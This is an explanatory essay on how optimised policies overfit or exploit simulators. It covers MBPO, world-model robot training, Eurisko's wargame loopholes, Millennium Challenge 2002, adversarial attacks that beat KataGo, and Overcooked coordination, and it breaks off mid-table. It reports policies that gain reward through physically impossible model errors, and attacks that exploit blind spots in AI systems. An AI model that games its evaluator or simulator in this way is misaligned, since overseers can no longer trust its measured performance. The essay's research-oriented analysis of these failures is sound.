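Janner and colleagues combined their ensemble with short rollouts that start from real situations. Their algorithm, MBPO, repeats these steps:

1. Run the current policy in the real environment and store what happens.
2. Train the ensemble on everything stored so far.
3. Pick a stored situation at random and run the current policy from there for $k$ steps in the ensemble. Do this many times.
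4. Improve the policy using these simulated steps.

In a 1,000-step task, a model that starts at the beginning has to predict hundreds of steps correctly to give the policy useful training data from near the end. MBPO can start at step 900 of a real run and predict only a few steps from there.

The best length for these rollouts depends on two sources of error. Longer rollouts accumulate more model errors, but shorter ones rely more on situations that an older policy reached, which may differ from those the new policy would reach. Janner and colleagues derived a limit on how far the real return can fall below the estimated one. It simplifies to

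$$2R_{\max}\left[\frac{\gamma^{k}\epsilon_\pi}{(1-\gamma)^2} + \frac{k\,\epsilon_m}{1-\gamma}\right]$$

Here $R_{\max}$ is the largest possible reward, $\epsilon_\pi$ measures how much the new policy's choices differ from the old one's, and $\epsilon_m$ is the model's error per step in the situations the new policy leads to. Adding one more step to a rollout of length $k$ lowers this limit only if $\gamma^k\epsilon_\pi$ is greater than $\epsilon_m$. If $\gamma$ is 0.99 and $\epsilon_\pi$ is 0.10, the best length is 69 steps when $\epsilon_m$ is 0.05, 11 when it is 0.09, and 0 when it is 0.10 or more.

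Janner and colleagues' first version of this limit implied that the engineer shouldn't use the model at all. They had measured the model's error only on the old policy's data, so they assumed the worst about the new policy and added $2\epsilon_\pi$ to the error. The total is always greater than $\epsilon_\pi$, which makes the best rollout length zero. They then measured how the error actually grew as the policy changed. It grew more slowly when the model had more training data, which justified using some simulated steps, but not any particular number.

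MBPO's rollout length came from experiments that used standard simulated robots as the real environment. On a one-legged hopping robot, the best results came from starting with one-step rollouts and gradually increasing the length to 15. Using one step throughout kept much of the benefit. Rollouts of 200 steps were still fairly accurate but gave worse policies, and rollouts of 500 steps were too inaccurate to learn from. On a four-legged robot, MBPO needed 300,000 real steps to match the performance that a leading model-free method reached in 3 million.

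Janner and colleagues also looked for signs that policies were exploiting the model and found few. The hopping policy's returns in the model closely tracked its real returns, and across the tasks the model tended to underestimate real returns. This is encouraging, but the policies kept collecting fresh data from the environment, so any trick that worked only in the model would soon have failed there.

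Fresh data also protect MBPO when all its models share an error. Short rollouts give the error less time to accumulate, but they can't correct a wrong prediction about a single step. If none of the courier's networks has learned about broken lights, even short rollouts will get them wrong. But once a van gets stuck behind a broken light, the delay enters the records and the networks can learn from it. A firm that trains only on old records doesn't get this correction.

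Short rollouts can also make a policy short-sighted. *A Contraction Approach to Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2020) shows that they greatly reduce the error in total reward, but in an extreme case the resulting policy ignores future rewards entirely. MBPO reduces this problem with a network that estimates the reward after the rollout ends, though that estimate can be wrong too. *Trust the Model Where It Trusts Itself* (2024) proposes using longer rollouts where the model seems reliable.

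### Training entirely inside large models

By 2025, world models could support much longer tasks. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) describes Dreamer 4, an agent trained to find diamonds in the video game Minecraft, which can take more than 20,000 mouse and keyboard actions. Dreamer 4 learned only from recordings and never practised in the game. An earlier version of Dreamer also found diamonds, but it trained in the game itself for up to 100 million steps (*Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*, 2023).

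Dreamer 4 first learns to predict video of the game, then to imitate the recorded players and predict rewards. Finally, it improves its policy by reinforcement learning inside the world model. This last stage keeps the policy near the recorded data by starting every rollout from a recorded situation, as in MBPO, and by penalizing the policy for departing too far from the one that imitates the players.

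Amigo and colleagues trained policies from scratch inside world models and then ran them on real robots without further training. A robot arm pushed a T-shaped block into position in nine of ten trials, a four-legged robot pushed a cube into a goal in nine of ten, and a humanoid grasped and lifted a box in eight of ten. Policies trained with PPO in the same world models succeeded in only one, four and one of ten trials, respectively, so some of the success came from the training method. On the humanoid, a policy that imitated human demonstrations succeeded in seven trials, so the world model's advantage there could be chance.

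The policy also earned reward in the humanoid's world model through physically impossible events. In one simulated run, it moved the robot's hand into a lifting pose and the box teleported into its grasp. In another, the hand stayed well away from the box and pulled it closer with what the researchers called an "invisible force". After training on 16.5 hours of recordings, the model evidently still hadn't learned that a box stays still when nothing touches it.

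The researchers took the policies that had exploited these errors, ran them on the real robot and trained the model on recordings of what happened. Seven rounds added 4.4 hours of recordings, after which the model no longer showed the box teleporting or moving by itself in those situations. This corrects errors that an ensemble would miss, because the recordings show the real box staying still even if every model predicts that it will move. However, it requires using a real robot to run policies that are known to be wrong.

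Others update the older defences. *WoVR* (2026) describes robot rollouts in which early errors build up until the model predicts success on a task the real robot would have failed. It starts rollouts close to decisive moments, such as when the hand touches an object, so that errors have less time to build up. *HaWMPO* (2026) trains a separate network to estimate how unrealistic each part of a rollout is, and gives the policy less reward for the least realistic parts. This is a form of uncertainty penalty, and it works only if the separate network can detect the error.

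### Video models as robot test beds

A world model can also test a policy that was trained elsewhere. This is useful for robots that follow written instructions, because testing them in the real world on every combination of object, room and request would take far too long. The engineer gives a video model a picture of the starting scene. The policy chooses a movement, the model generates video of the result, and the policy uses that video to choose its next movement. A person or another AI model then judges whether the robot completed the task. Quevedo, Liang and Yang (2025), in *Evaluating Robot Policies in a World Model*, found that such tests ranked policies in the right order, although the model still did not reliably simulate realistic contact between objects.

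Researchers usually report Pearson's correlation coefficient between the predicted and real success rates. It is 1 when the two rates, plotted against each other, lie exactly on a rising straight line. Google DeepMind's *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025) checked its video model against more than 1,600 real trials, covering eight versions of a policy and five tasks. *PlayWorld* (2026) used 20 real trials and 50 simulated ones for each policy, and *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) tested six policies on the same 90 starting scenes. *RoboScape* (2025) compared its results with those from a physics simulator instead of a real robot, so its coefficient doesn't measure the physics simulator's own errors.

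| Source | What it compared | Correlation |
|---|---|---:|
| *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* | Six policies on real robots | 0.98 |
| *PlayWorld* | Various policies on a real robot | 0.88 |
| *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* | One policy on real robots, with changed objects and surroundings | 0.86 |
| *RoboScape* | Versions of one policy in a physics simulator | 0.95 |

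The highest figure comes from an easier test. In *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations*, the model received the complete sequence of movements each policy had already made. The policies didn't react to the generated video, so errors in it couldn't change their movements.

Predicted success rates can also be wrong when the correlation is high. If three policies succeed 40%, 60% and 80% of the time and the model predicts 20%, 40% and 60%, the correlation is 1 even though every prediction is 20 percentage points too low. Google DeepMind's model predicted success rates that were too low. In *Persistent Robot World Models* (2026), both models tested instead made tasks too easy, though that comparison had only five real trials per task and policy.

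Simulator errors that make a task too easy are more dangerous than those that make it too hard, because they can make a bad policy look good. *DreamTrue* (2026) reports that existing video models sometimes showed a robot completing a task after its grasp had failed. The problem was worst for policies that rarely succeeded. A new training method cut the average error in predicted success rates from 12.9 to 7.1 percentage points, measured against success rates in a physics simulator.

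Many engineers only need to know which policy is better, and they often measure how well a model ranks policies with mean maximum rank violation (MMRV). For each policy, they take the largest real difference in success rate among the pairs that the model puts in the wrong order, then average these differences over all the policies. An MMRV of zero means that every pair is in the right order. *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* reports 0.002. Google DeepMind's figure for one policy under changed conditions was 0.06, and its model correctly predicted that unfamiliar objects would cause more trouble than a new background.

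A learned simulator's ranking of robot policies can depend on how much computing time the engineer allows. *Video World Models Need Predictable Latents* (2026) tested several video models that generate each prediction by refining it in steps. With only two steps, the policy Octo ranked above OpenVLA in some of the models, although OpenVLA does better on real robots.

Good agreement on a few policies also doesn't show that the model is safe to optimise against. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) warns that a model tuned on familiar policies may misjudge one that reaches new situations or exploits an error in the video. The six policies in the 0.98 result were not chosen for their scores in the model. If an engineer used the same model to pick the best of 10,000 policies, the optimizer's curse would apply, and the search could find a rare flaw that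 the test of six missed.

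## Two wargames won through the rules: Eurisko in 1981 and Millennium Challenge in 2002

A search can also find rare flaws in simulators made of hand-written rules. In 1981 Douglas Lenat, a computer scientist at Stanford University, entered a wargame tournament with a fleet designed largely by his program Eurisko, and won by using rules that made little sense for real ships. In 2002 a retired Marine general sank much of a simulated American fleet in a military exercise. People still disagree about whether he had found a weakness in the fleet or in the simulation.

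### A trillion credits to spend

Trillion Credit Squadron is a contest in designing space fleets for the science-fiction game Traveller. Each player has a trillion credits to spend. Players first design individual ships, trading off weapons, armour, agility and fuel, and then group them into a fleet (Lenat, 1983, *EURISKO*). The rules run to more than a hundred pages. The battles needed little tactical skill, so the better design usually won.

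A ship had about 50 parameters with roughly ten possible values each, which allowed about $10^{50}$ designs. A fleet could include up to 100 different designs. The game's designers had looked for the best fleet with linear programming, a method for finding the best mix of quantities when each contributes in proportion to its amount. The best fleet in their model had about 20 huge ships. Most entrants settled on similar fleets, and Lenat gave Eurisko one to start from.

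### How the program searched

Lenat entered 146 concepts by hand, including armour, missiles and fleet battles. Each concept was a record with named entries called slots. The energy gun's slots included its chances of hitting at short range, its zero chance at long range, and its "worth", a rating of up to 1,000 for how useful it was on a ship.

Eurisko's heuristics, the rules of thumb that guided its search, were records of the same kind, with slots for their conditions, actions and worth, so the program could change a heuristic the same way it changed a ship. Lenat had found earlier that small edits to heuristics written as ordinary program code almost always produced useless rules. When he spread each heuristic over dozens of slots, a small edit usually produced a rule that still made sense. Haase (1987), in *Discovery Systems*, credits Lenat with discovering that programs of this type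 need this kind of close match between how they represent an idea and what the idea means.

For fleet design, the search worked roughly as follows:

1. Change the current fleet, for example by altering the number of ships or their weapons, and discard the result if it breaks the game's rules.
2. Simulate a battle between the new fleet and an earlier one.
3. Compare the two fleets and write several design rules, any of which would have favoured the winner.
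4. Check these rules against past battles. If more than one survives, design fleets that follow one rule and break another, and simulate battles between them.
5. Use the surviving rules to choose the next changes.

The changes were random at first, then began to favour more ships, smaller ships and heavier armour. Eurisko found that a ship could carry enough armour to stop energy guns completely, and the gun's worth fell from 500 to 100. It also concluded that a weapon that can't hit at one range is probably not worth having in large numbers. Lenat thought this was good advice, although the gun's main problem was armour. A more general heuristic was that the best choice in this game was nearly always near an extreme but not at it.

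Lenat's program used 1,300 hours of computing time on the problem. Each simulated battle took between 2 and 30 minutes, so the program could have run between 2,600 and 39,000 battles if the machines had done nothing else.

### Ninety-six ships and a lifeboat

The fleet that Lenat took to the 1981 tournament had 96 ships, just under the limit of 100. Seventy-five were of one type, slow and heavily armoured, with many small missile weapons. Most opponents had about 20 ships, each with a gun that could destroy a ship in one shot. Lenat describes a typical battle between the two:

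| Exchanges of fire | Opponent's ships | Eurisko's ships |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 20 | 96 |
| 1 | 15 | 81 |
| 2 | 11 | 70 |
| 4 | 1 | 46 |

In the first exchange, the opponent sank 15 of Eurisko's ships and lost five. But those five were a quarter of its fleet, while the 15 were less than a sixth of Eurisko's, so the opponent lost firepower faster and was finished after one more exchange.

Other strengths came from odd details of the rules. When a ship's crew took a hit, the number of survivors fell to the next lower power of ten, so a crew of 370 became 100 and a crew of 82 became 10. Eurisko designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them 101. The first hit left 100 people, which was still enough to run the ship. Most of the ships also carried one laser just to absorb damage, because the rules distributed damage unrealistically.

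Eurisko found another trick by accident. In one simulated battle, the only survivor of a bad fleet was a lifeboat so small and agile that nothing could hit it. The rules let players withdraw damaged ships and repair them, so a player who was losing could leave the lifeboat in the front line, repair everything else and start the battle again, as often as necessary. Lenat explained this to his opponent in the final, who did some calculations and surrendered.

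The organisers then banned repairs and made other changes that left many of Eurisko's designs illegal or useless, but its general heuristics still worked. Its 1982 fleet, made up mostly of very fast ships with no armour, also won. According to a LessWrong wiki entry by Alex_Altair, Swimmer963 and cubefox, the organisers told Lenat that they would cancel the contest if he entered again, and he agreed to stay out.

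Anyone who drew a lesson about armour from the 1981 result would have had to reverse it a year later. The preference for small weapons lasted longer. The 1982 fleet still had no large guns, even though the new rules made them much cheaper. That choice depended less on particular rules, but it had still won battles in only one game.

### Whose victory it was

Lenat reviewed the results after about every 12 hours of computing. He deleted heuristics he thought were wrong and rewarded those he liked. He gave himself 60% of the credit for the win and Eurisko 40%, and wrote that neither could have won alone. By his account, the program produced all the innovative designs and identified most of them as important.

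Others give the program less credit. A contributor to the LessWrong discussion *Replicating Douglas Lenat's Traveller TCS win* thinks Lenat probably won the tournament himself and used Eurisko to run simulations that would have been tedious by hand. Lenat's own paper partly supports this view. It reports that the runner-up in 1981 had a similar, less extreme fleet, so someone else had evidently arrived at the basic design. But Lenat also reports that nobody connected with Eurisko had played the game or seen it played before the tournament, so he couldn't have drawn on experience. The details of the search come from Lenat, and his daily selection makes it hard to separate his contribution from the program's.

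The winning fleet did not overfit its simulator. The referees applied the same written rules that Eurisko had used in its simulated battles, so those rules were the real environment of the contest. The designers' 20-ship fleet is a better example of overfitting. It was the best fleet in their linear model but lost in the actual game, perhaps because a linear model can't easily represent sudden thresholds like the one for crews.

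Eurisko's fleet would have been a case of overfitting only if a navy had taken it as advice. Lenat wrote that most of the program's findings were about the fine structure of the rules and had little to do with the real world. A captain at sea who took two extra sailors on board would gain nothing from the game's power-of-ten rule, because real casualties don't follow it.

### The attack on the fleet

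Millennium Challenge 2002 was supposed to teach lessons about real war. U.S. Joint Forces Command, which developed new ways for the American services to fight together, ran the exercise from 24 July to 15 August 2002. It cost $250 million and involved 13,500 people. Some forces were live and others were simulated on linked systems. The exercise used a scenario set in 2007 to test "rapid decisive operations", the idea that better information and greater speed would let American forces win quickly.

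Zenko (2015), in *Millennium Challenge*, reconstructed the events from interviews with senior participants and the command's final report. Lieutenant General B. B. Bell led the 350 people on the American side, called Blue. Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine lieutenant general, led the 90 on the opposing side, called Red, which most participants took to represent Iran or Iraq. A control group decided the outcomes and could intervene. Before the exercise, the head of the command, General Buck Kernan, had promised free play and told reporters that Red could win.

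Blue began with an ultimatum whose last demand was surrender. Van Riper expected Red's leaders to refuse and Blue to attack, so he struck first. Red launched missiles from land, commercial ships and low-flying aircraft, while speedboats loaded with explosives rushed the fleet. In Zenko's account, the attack overwhelmed Aegis, the radar and missile system that protects American ships, and sank 19 ships, including an aircraft carrier. Van Riper said the attack took five or ten minutes.

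Van Riper (2002) gives a much smaller official result in *Opposition Force Senior Mentor's Observations of Millennium Challenge 2002*, a report he wrote in August 2002 and the Pentagon partly declassified in 2024. He says the control group ruled that Red had destroyed only four ships, none of them a major warship or a ship carrying marines. He adds that the group had chosen the number by working backwards from the minimum Blue needed to continue.

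### A real weakness

On one reading, the attack showed that American ships in a confined sea were vulnerable to a sudden mass of missiles, and the command then suppressed the result. Bell, who had lost the fleet, called it a disaster "from which we all learned a great lesson". According to Zenko's summary of the command's final report, Red surprised Blue largely because Blue kept to well-known American tactics.

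Van Riper's report also describes two warnings that Blue missed. An intelligence summary dated 15 July judged that Red was training to hit a valuable American ship with missiles from aircraft and from the surface at almost the same time. On 26 July, about two-thirds of the aircraft Van Riper planned to use flew a rehearsal over land, and he saw no reaction from Blue. A faulty model of missile defence wouldn't explain why Blue's commanders failed to act on these warnings.

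The attack suggests a narrower weakness than some later accounts claim. The National Security Archive's *Rigged War Game Exposed US Vulnerability Low Tech Warfare* (2024) quotes Nate Jones, who requested the declassification, as saying that the findings foreshadowed the challenges of the 2003 invasion of Iraq. But the trouble American forces later had on land in Iraq is weak evidence of whether missiles would have sunk their ships.

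### Claimed artefacts

The opposite reading is that Red won because of errors in the simulation and the limits of a peacetime exercise. *Millennium Challenge 2002* (2018), a post on the naval blog Naval Gazing, collects most of these claims but admits that it can't verify them.

The most serious one concerns missile defence. According to the blog Naval Gazing, the program that modelled the ships' defences couldn't handle civilian air traffic and kept shooting at airliners, so somebody turned it off. This explanation goes back to what Kernan and other generals said after the exercise. If it is right, the fleet was defenceless for a reason that had nothing to do with real ships. But Naval Gazing also notes that the command's 752-page final report doesn't give this as the cause of the losses.

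Van Riper describes a more limited fault, a previously unrecognised problem in the linked simulations that kept Blue's missiles from shooting down missiles launched from aircraft. A retired naval officer with 30 years' experience in surface warfare had assessed the original losses. Once the fault was known, he removed every hit by an air-launched missile and found that Red would have sunk only one fewer ship, the cruiser Antietam. This correction favoured Blue, since real defences would probably have missed some of those missiles.

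If that was the only fault, most of the result stands. But if the whole defence program was off, the missiles launched from land and ships also met no resistance, and the recount didn't correct for that. Zenko writes that the attack overwhelmed the defences, which implies that they were working. The accounts conflict on whether they were, and the official report doesn't resolve it.

Other errors helped Blue. Van Riper calculated that Blue fired 67 more missile-defence interceptors than it could have had in 2007, even if the first 50 had arrived a year early. Blue also had equipment that the Pentagon didn't plan to field until well after 2007, including an airborne laser. A corrected simulation might therefore have been harder for Blue in some respects.

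The position of the ships is another claimed artefact, and the evidence for it is stronger. Naval Gazing reports that a live landing was confined to a small area to avoid civilian traffic. When the real ships entered that area, the simulation moved their digital copies to match, which put them much closer to the enemy shore than a wartime commander would have chosen. Van Riper doesn't mention this fault, but he confirms that the starting positions were artificial. The control group had let Blue's forces deploy without interference, so a carrier group and a marine force were already in the Gulf when play began.

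The same decision also hurt Red, which had planned to lay mines and fire missiles at ships on their way in. The short range was also partly realistic. The U.S. Naval Institute's *World Naval Developments War Game Raises Questions* (2002) points out that distances in the Strait of Hormuz are very short and that many small boats could move there without revealing their purpose. Any fleet that enters the Gulf must accept some of this danger. In a real war, though, Blue could have waited outside until its aircraft had destroyed more of Red's launchers.

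Naval Gazing also suggests that Van Riper may have timed the attack using his knowledge of the exercise timetable. The live troops were available for just 36 hours, so a player who knew this could guess when Blue would land. Van Riper writes that he had no access to Blue's information and that software removed Blue's true positions from his screens. Blue had also given Red a deadline of 10 a.m. on 27 July, which gave him a reason for his timing within the scenario. But if the organisers chose that deadline to suit the live troops, he still had a more convenient warning than a real enemy could expect.

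Red also avoided radio and sent its most sensitive messages by courier. Critics have claimed that the simulated couriers travelled as fast as a radio signal. Even if they did, their speed would hardly have affected the opening attack. The U.S. Naval Institute explains that motorcycle messengers can deliver orders in advance, and it repeats a leaked account in which a code word in a radio broadcast of the call to prayer started the attack. Courier speed would have mattered more in the following days, when Red had to react to Blue's moves.

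Naval Gazing also repeats a claim by the naval analyst Stuart Slade that Red's small boats would have sunk under the weight of their missiles. If Slade is right, the missile attack from small boats was impossible. Accounts differ on what the boats carried. Zenko describes boats full of explosives, whereas a report from Inside the Pentagon, reposted by OODA Loop, describes patrol boats and converted civilian craft firing cruise missiles. Van Riper, who commanded the boats, concluded that they had "minimal effects" over the exercise as a whole, which gives little support to the popular story that speedboats defeated a navy.

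### The restart and the script

Kernan ordered the control group to refloat the ships. Troops at several American bases were waiting to carry out their part of the exercise, and without a fleet there would have been no landing. Restarting was reasonable, but the organisers could still have recorded the loss, investigated it and used the remaining time for something else.

Besides restarting the exercise, they forbade Red to fire on the aircraft bringing Blue's troops and told it to put its air defences in the open, where Blue could destroy them. Van Riper objected and stepped down as commander six days into the exercise. Later, Blue's planners found they couldn't assemble enough force to take four defended islands, so the control group had Red's troops on two of them surrender.

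U.S. Joint Forces Command's *Millennium Challenge 2002 Final Report* says, in a passage that Zenko quotes, that Red's play was "constrained to the point where the end state was scripted". The same report opens by calling the exercise "the most extensive and realistic assessment of our concepts to date". According to The Spokesman-Review, it described the loss of a carrier group as only "moderately unsuccessful".

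The evidence for scripting is much better than the evidence about the attack, because Van Riper and the command agree that scripting occurred. It's less clear when it began. Van Riper writes that the result was fixed from at least 31 July, several days after play started, and a detailed 2006 analysis, *XI. Conclusion as to MC 02*, could not establish that the organisers had fixed it from the beginning. But a scripted ending doesn't make the opening attack more realistic, since a player can exploit a bad simulation and later be subject to unfair rulings.

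Blue's later success is poor evidence that rapid decisive operations would work, because the people who decided the outcomes removed whatever stood in the way of Blue's plan. The same thing had happened on a smaller scale in the previous year's exercise. The control group told Van Riper that Blue had destroyed all 21 of his buried missiles, although Blue's commander had never known where they were. The organisers assumed that future sensors would find them.

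### Exploit or discovery

Experts' surprise at a plan doesn't show whether it exploits a flaw in the simulation or is a real discovery. Experienced Traveller players jeered at both of Eurisko's fleets, and Kernan told Van Riper that a real enemy "would never have done what you did". Experts can react this way because the plan relies on something false, or because they have never thought of such a plan.

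A better method is to identify what the plan depends on, correct that part of the simulator and run the plan again. Banning repairs tested Eurisko's lifeboat in this way, and the lifeboat became almost useless. Recounting the air-launched hits corrected one fault in Millennium Challenge, and the attack still succeeded. The forward gun attack that AI pilots used in simulated dogfights needs the same kind of check. To settle the larger dispute over Van Riper's attack, the command would have needed to repeat it against a fleet with working defences, starting from positions that a wartime commander might have chosen.

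Blue fended off Red's attacks after the restart, but this doesn't settle the matter, because Blue may have corrected a tactical mistake once it knew about the danger. The control group was also restricting Red more and more, so the later attacks weren't a fair repetition of the first.

How the planner found the plan is also useful evidence. Eurisko could run thousands of battles and keep whatever won, so it could find loopholes that nobody knew about. Van Riper made one large attack and couldn't test thousands of versions in the simulator first, so he is unlikely to have tuned his plan to an unknown fault in the missile-defence software, although the fault could still have helped him by luck. Human planners can more easily exploit conditions they can see or work out, such as a fleet that starts close to shore or troops who must land by a certain date.

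How much evidence a plan needs also depends on how it will be used. A navy would need good evidence that Eurisko's fleet would work at sea before building it, but could act on much weaker evidence that an attack like Van Riper's would succeed, because testing its missile defences against a sudden mass attack costs far less than losing a carrier.

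## When the simulated opponent is the error: Go programs and cooking partners

A Go program's practice games, like Eurisko's simulated battles, follow the real rules, so the simulator can be wrong only about the opponent. In self-play, the opponent is a copy of the policy being trained, and the policy can overfit to opponents like itself. The same problem can arise when AI pilots train for dogfights or when military planning software tests its plans against a simulated enemy.

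### What self-play guarantees

In a two-player zero-sum game, one player's gain is the other's loss. Every such game has a value $v$, the highest average return a player can secure whatever the opponent does:

$$v = \max_{\pi}\min_{\mu} J(\pi,\mu)$$

Here $\pi$ is the player's policy and $\mu$ is the opponent's. A policy that reaches this maximum is called a minimax policy. No opponent can reduce its average return below $v$, and an opponent's mistakes can only help it. In Go, if a win counts as 1, a loss counts as 0 and the players take each colour equally often, $v$ is one half. A policy's exploitability is how far its return falls below $v$ when it plays the opponent that does best against it.

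Some idealised forms of self-play provably converge to a minimax policy, but others can cycle. In rock-paper-scissors, if each new policy only has to beat the latest one, training goes from rock to paper to scissors and back to rock, and each of these policies has an opponent that beats it every time. If each new policy instead has to beat the average of all the earlier ones, that average approaches playing each move a third of the time, which no opponent can exploit.

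Go has about $10^{172}$ possible positions, so a program can only approximate this process. It practises mostly on positions that two copies of itself tend to reach. Training does not penalise a serious misjudgement of some other kind of position if neither copy ever steers the game there. Czarnecki and colleagues had argued in 2020 that cycles like the one in rock-paper-scissors become rarer in real games as players get stronger, which suggested that the best Go programs would be hard to exploit.

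### A weak player that beats KataGo

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, tested this on KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. KataGo's neural network suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning, and a search then explores how the game might continue. The search is measured in visits, roughly the number of positions KataGo examines before each move. The researchers estimated that KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players at 4,096 visits.

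Researchers froze a copy of KataGo and trained a second program, the adversary, solely to beat that copy. The adversary had to play by the normal rules, but it could run KataGo's network on any position to predict its likely replies. The adversary began with random moves and faced early, weak versions of KataGo before stronger ones.

The first successful adversary won by getting KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under the scoring rules. The researchers then barred KataGo from passing until a pass could no longer change the result, and this adversary lost all of its next 1,000 games.

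They trained another adversary against the repaired program, using about 14% of the computing that had gone into KataGo. This one leads KataGo to form a large ring of connected stones, then captures the whole ring. It also beat the original KataGo, without the ban on early passes:

| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Adversary's win rate |
|---:|---:|---:|
| No search | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
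| 1,000,000 | 50 | 82% |
| 10,000,000 | 50 | 72% |

At 4,096 visits, KataGo's exploitability is therefore at least about 0.47, out of a maximum of 0.5. More search helped, but at ten million visits a single move takes more than an hour on a powerful home computer.

For most of a typical game, KataGo's network estimated its chance of winning at above 99%, and the estimate often fell sharply only one move before the capture. The adversary is a poor Go player that loses to human amateurs, but it beats KataGo, which beats professionals. The cycles in who beats whom therefore hadn't disappeared at high levels of skill.

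People can use the strategy too. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the research team, learned it from records of the adversary's games. Pelrine then won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server without a computer's help, including one in which the bot started with nine extra stones. With that advantage, a human professional would be almost certain to beat anyone. Other players have since beaten several other leading Go programs in the same way.

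KataGo had not exploited its simulator, because misjudging rings never raised its score in training. Its practice opponents simply never punished the mistake.

### Defences that stopped only the old attack

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of its self-play games from positions where the ring attack was under way. By May 2023, the original adversary lost all 50 games against KataGo, even with KataGo using only 32 visits. But Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further against the improved networks, and it won 47% of games against KataGo using 4,096 visits.

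Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested this defence in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, after KataGo had trained on many more such positions. They also tested two others. In one, an attacker and a defender took turns training against each other for nine rounds. In the other, they replaced KataGo's type of neural network with a vision transformer, because KataGo's developer had suggested that the usual type evaluates groups of stones using local patterns that fail on large groups. They then trained new adversaries against each defended program.

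| Defended program | New attack | Program's visits per move | Attack's win rate |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| KataGo, December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Two-stone gift | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Program after nine rounds | Ring, by the attacker from those rounds | 65,536 | 42% |
| Program after nine rounds | Ring, by a separately trained attacker | 512 | 81% |
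| Program after nine rounds | Ring, by a separately trained attacker | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

In the two-stone gift, KataGo needlessly gives up two stones, and a rule against repeating earlier positions then blocks the recapture it needs.

The defences made attacks harder. The separately trained attacker almost never won at 4,096 visits, where the original adversary had won 97% of games against an undefended KataGo. The program from the nine rounds lost only a few percent of its games to the attacks it had trained on. But a new adversary could still find a weakness in each defended program, often with a small fraction of the computing used to train that program.

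The courier firm had the same problem when it corrected its estimate for the main road and the untested river road then ranked first. The Go results are more discouraging, though, because most of the new attacks were variations on the old one. The programs learned to defend particular rings but still misjudged others, while human players find all the variations easy to handle.

A lack of varied opponents therefore may not be the whole explanation. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play is the cause, since the vision transformer had the same weakness, but they can't rule out a more general limit of neural networks. They suggest training against a much larger collection of attacks. This would take a lot of computing with current methods, because finding the attacks in their nine rounds took 18 times as much as training the defender.

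### Why cooperation is harder

Most people who play KataGo don't know the ring attack, and their ordinary mistakes make the game easier for KataGo. In a cooperative game, though, both players receive the same return, so one player's mistake lowers the score for both. Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) illustrate the difference with two small games in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*. In the competitive game, a program plans for 3 points against a perfect opponent and gets 7 when the opponent errs. In the cooperative game, it plans for 8 points with a perfect partner and gets 1 when the partner errs.

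Two policies that each play perfectly with a copy of themselves can also fail together. Suppose two vans meet on a narrow lane, and each has to pull over to its own left or right. They can pass if they make the same choice, but otherwise they block each other. A policy trained by self-play will settle on one side and pass every time in the simulator. If two firms train their policies separately, there is a 50% chance that they settle on different sides, and then their vans will never get past each other. This can't happen with minimax policies in a zero-sum game, because each one secures at least $v$ against any opponent.

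*OvercookedV2* (2025) measured the effect in a version of Overcooked, a video game in which players run a kitchen together. In one kitchen, agents trained by self-play averaged 154 points with their training partners, but −55 with agents trained the same way from different random starting points. No humans took part, so human error can't explain the drop.

### Cooking with people

Carroll and colleagues introduced a simplified version of Overcooked as a research test in 2019. Two cooks put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, put it in a dish and serve it for 20 points. The five kitchens include a cramped room where the cooks easily collide and a ring-shaped corridor where they have to agree on a direction.

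The researchers recorded pairs of people playing, split the records in half, and trained a network on each half to imitate the players. One imitator served as a training partner for a new agent, and the other stood in for a human in tests. They compared the new agent with one trained by self-play and with one from a group of three agents that had trained together.

The self-play agent and the group-trained agent scored very well with their training partners but far worse with the simulated human, often no better than a plain imitator. The agent trained with an imitator did much better with the simulated human. Some of the drop was unavoidable, since the simulated human was slower than a trained agent. But an agent trained with that exact simulated human scored well above the self-play agent, so a better partner for it was possible.

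Sixty people then played with one agent each. The agent trained with an imitator scored higher than the other two in three kitchens and about as well as the better of them in the remaining two. Its overall advantage over the self-play agent was statistically significant (p = 0.01) after the researchers removed 41 games, many because the person had mostly got in the agent's way to see what it would do. With those games included, the advantage was just short of significant (p = 0.06).

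In a kitchen with two pots, the self-play agents used only one. An agent would wait beside that pot for its human partner to collect the soup while the human was filling the other pot. In the ring-shaped corridor, an agent usually moved in one direction for each part of the job and kept colliding with its partner until the human gave way. Unlike KataGo's misjudgement of rings, these habits raised the score in training, because each agent's partner was a copy with the same habits and never got in the way.

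People partly made up for this by learning the agents' habits and working around them. Carroll and colleagues think this is why the differences were smaller with people than with the simulated human.

A planner can also overfit to a model of a human. Carroll and colleagues also built a planner that computed nearly optimal actions for a given partner. It did well when it had the exact model of the simulated human. When it planned for one imitator but played with the other, the pair often got stuck in a loop and scored little or nothing. The two imitators had learned from the same kind of data, so they probably resembled each other more than either resembled a real person.

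### Training with many partners

The main remedy is to train one agent with many different partners. This is domain randomisation, with partners varied instead of physics. Memory helps here too. A van trained with partners of both kinds can't know which way a stranger will pull over, but if the two meet again, it can copy what the other did the first time.

Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, introduced a simple version called Fictitious Co-Play, or FCP. They trained 32 agents separately by self-play and saved copies of each one untrained, half-trained and fully trained. They then trained a new agent with all 96 saved partners, which no longer learned. The partners had different habits because they came from separate training runs, and different levels of skill because they were saved at different stages. The agents in Carroll and colleagues'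 group of three trained together, which tends to make them play the same way.

To see which kind of variety mattered, Strouse and colleagues trained other agents with only the fully trained partners. They counted the soups each pair delivered per game, averaged over five kitchens.

| Test partner | Trained with all three stages | Trained with fully trained partners only |
|---|---:|---:|
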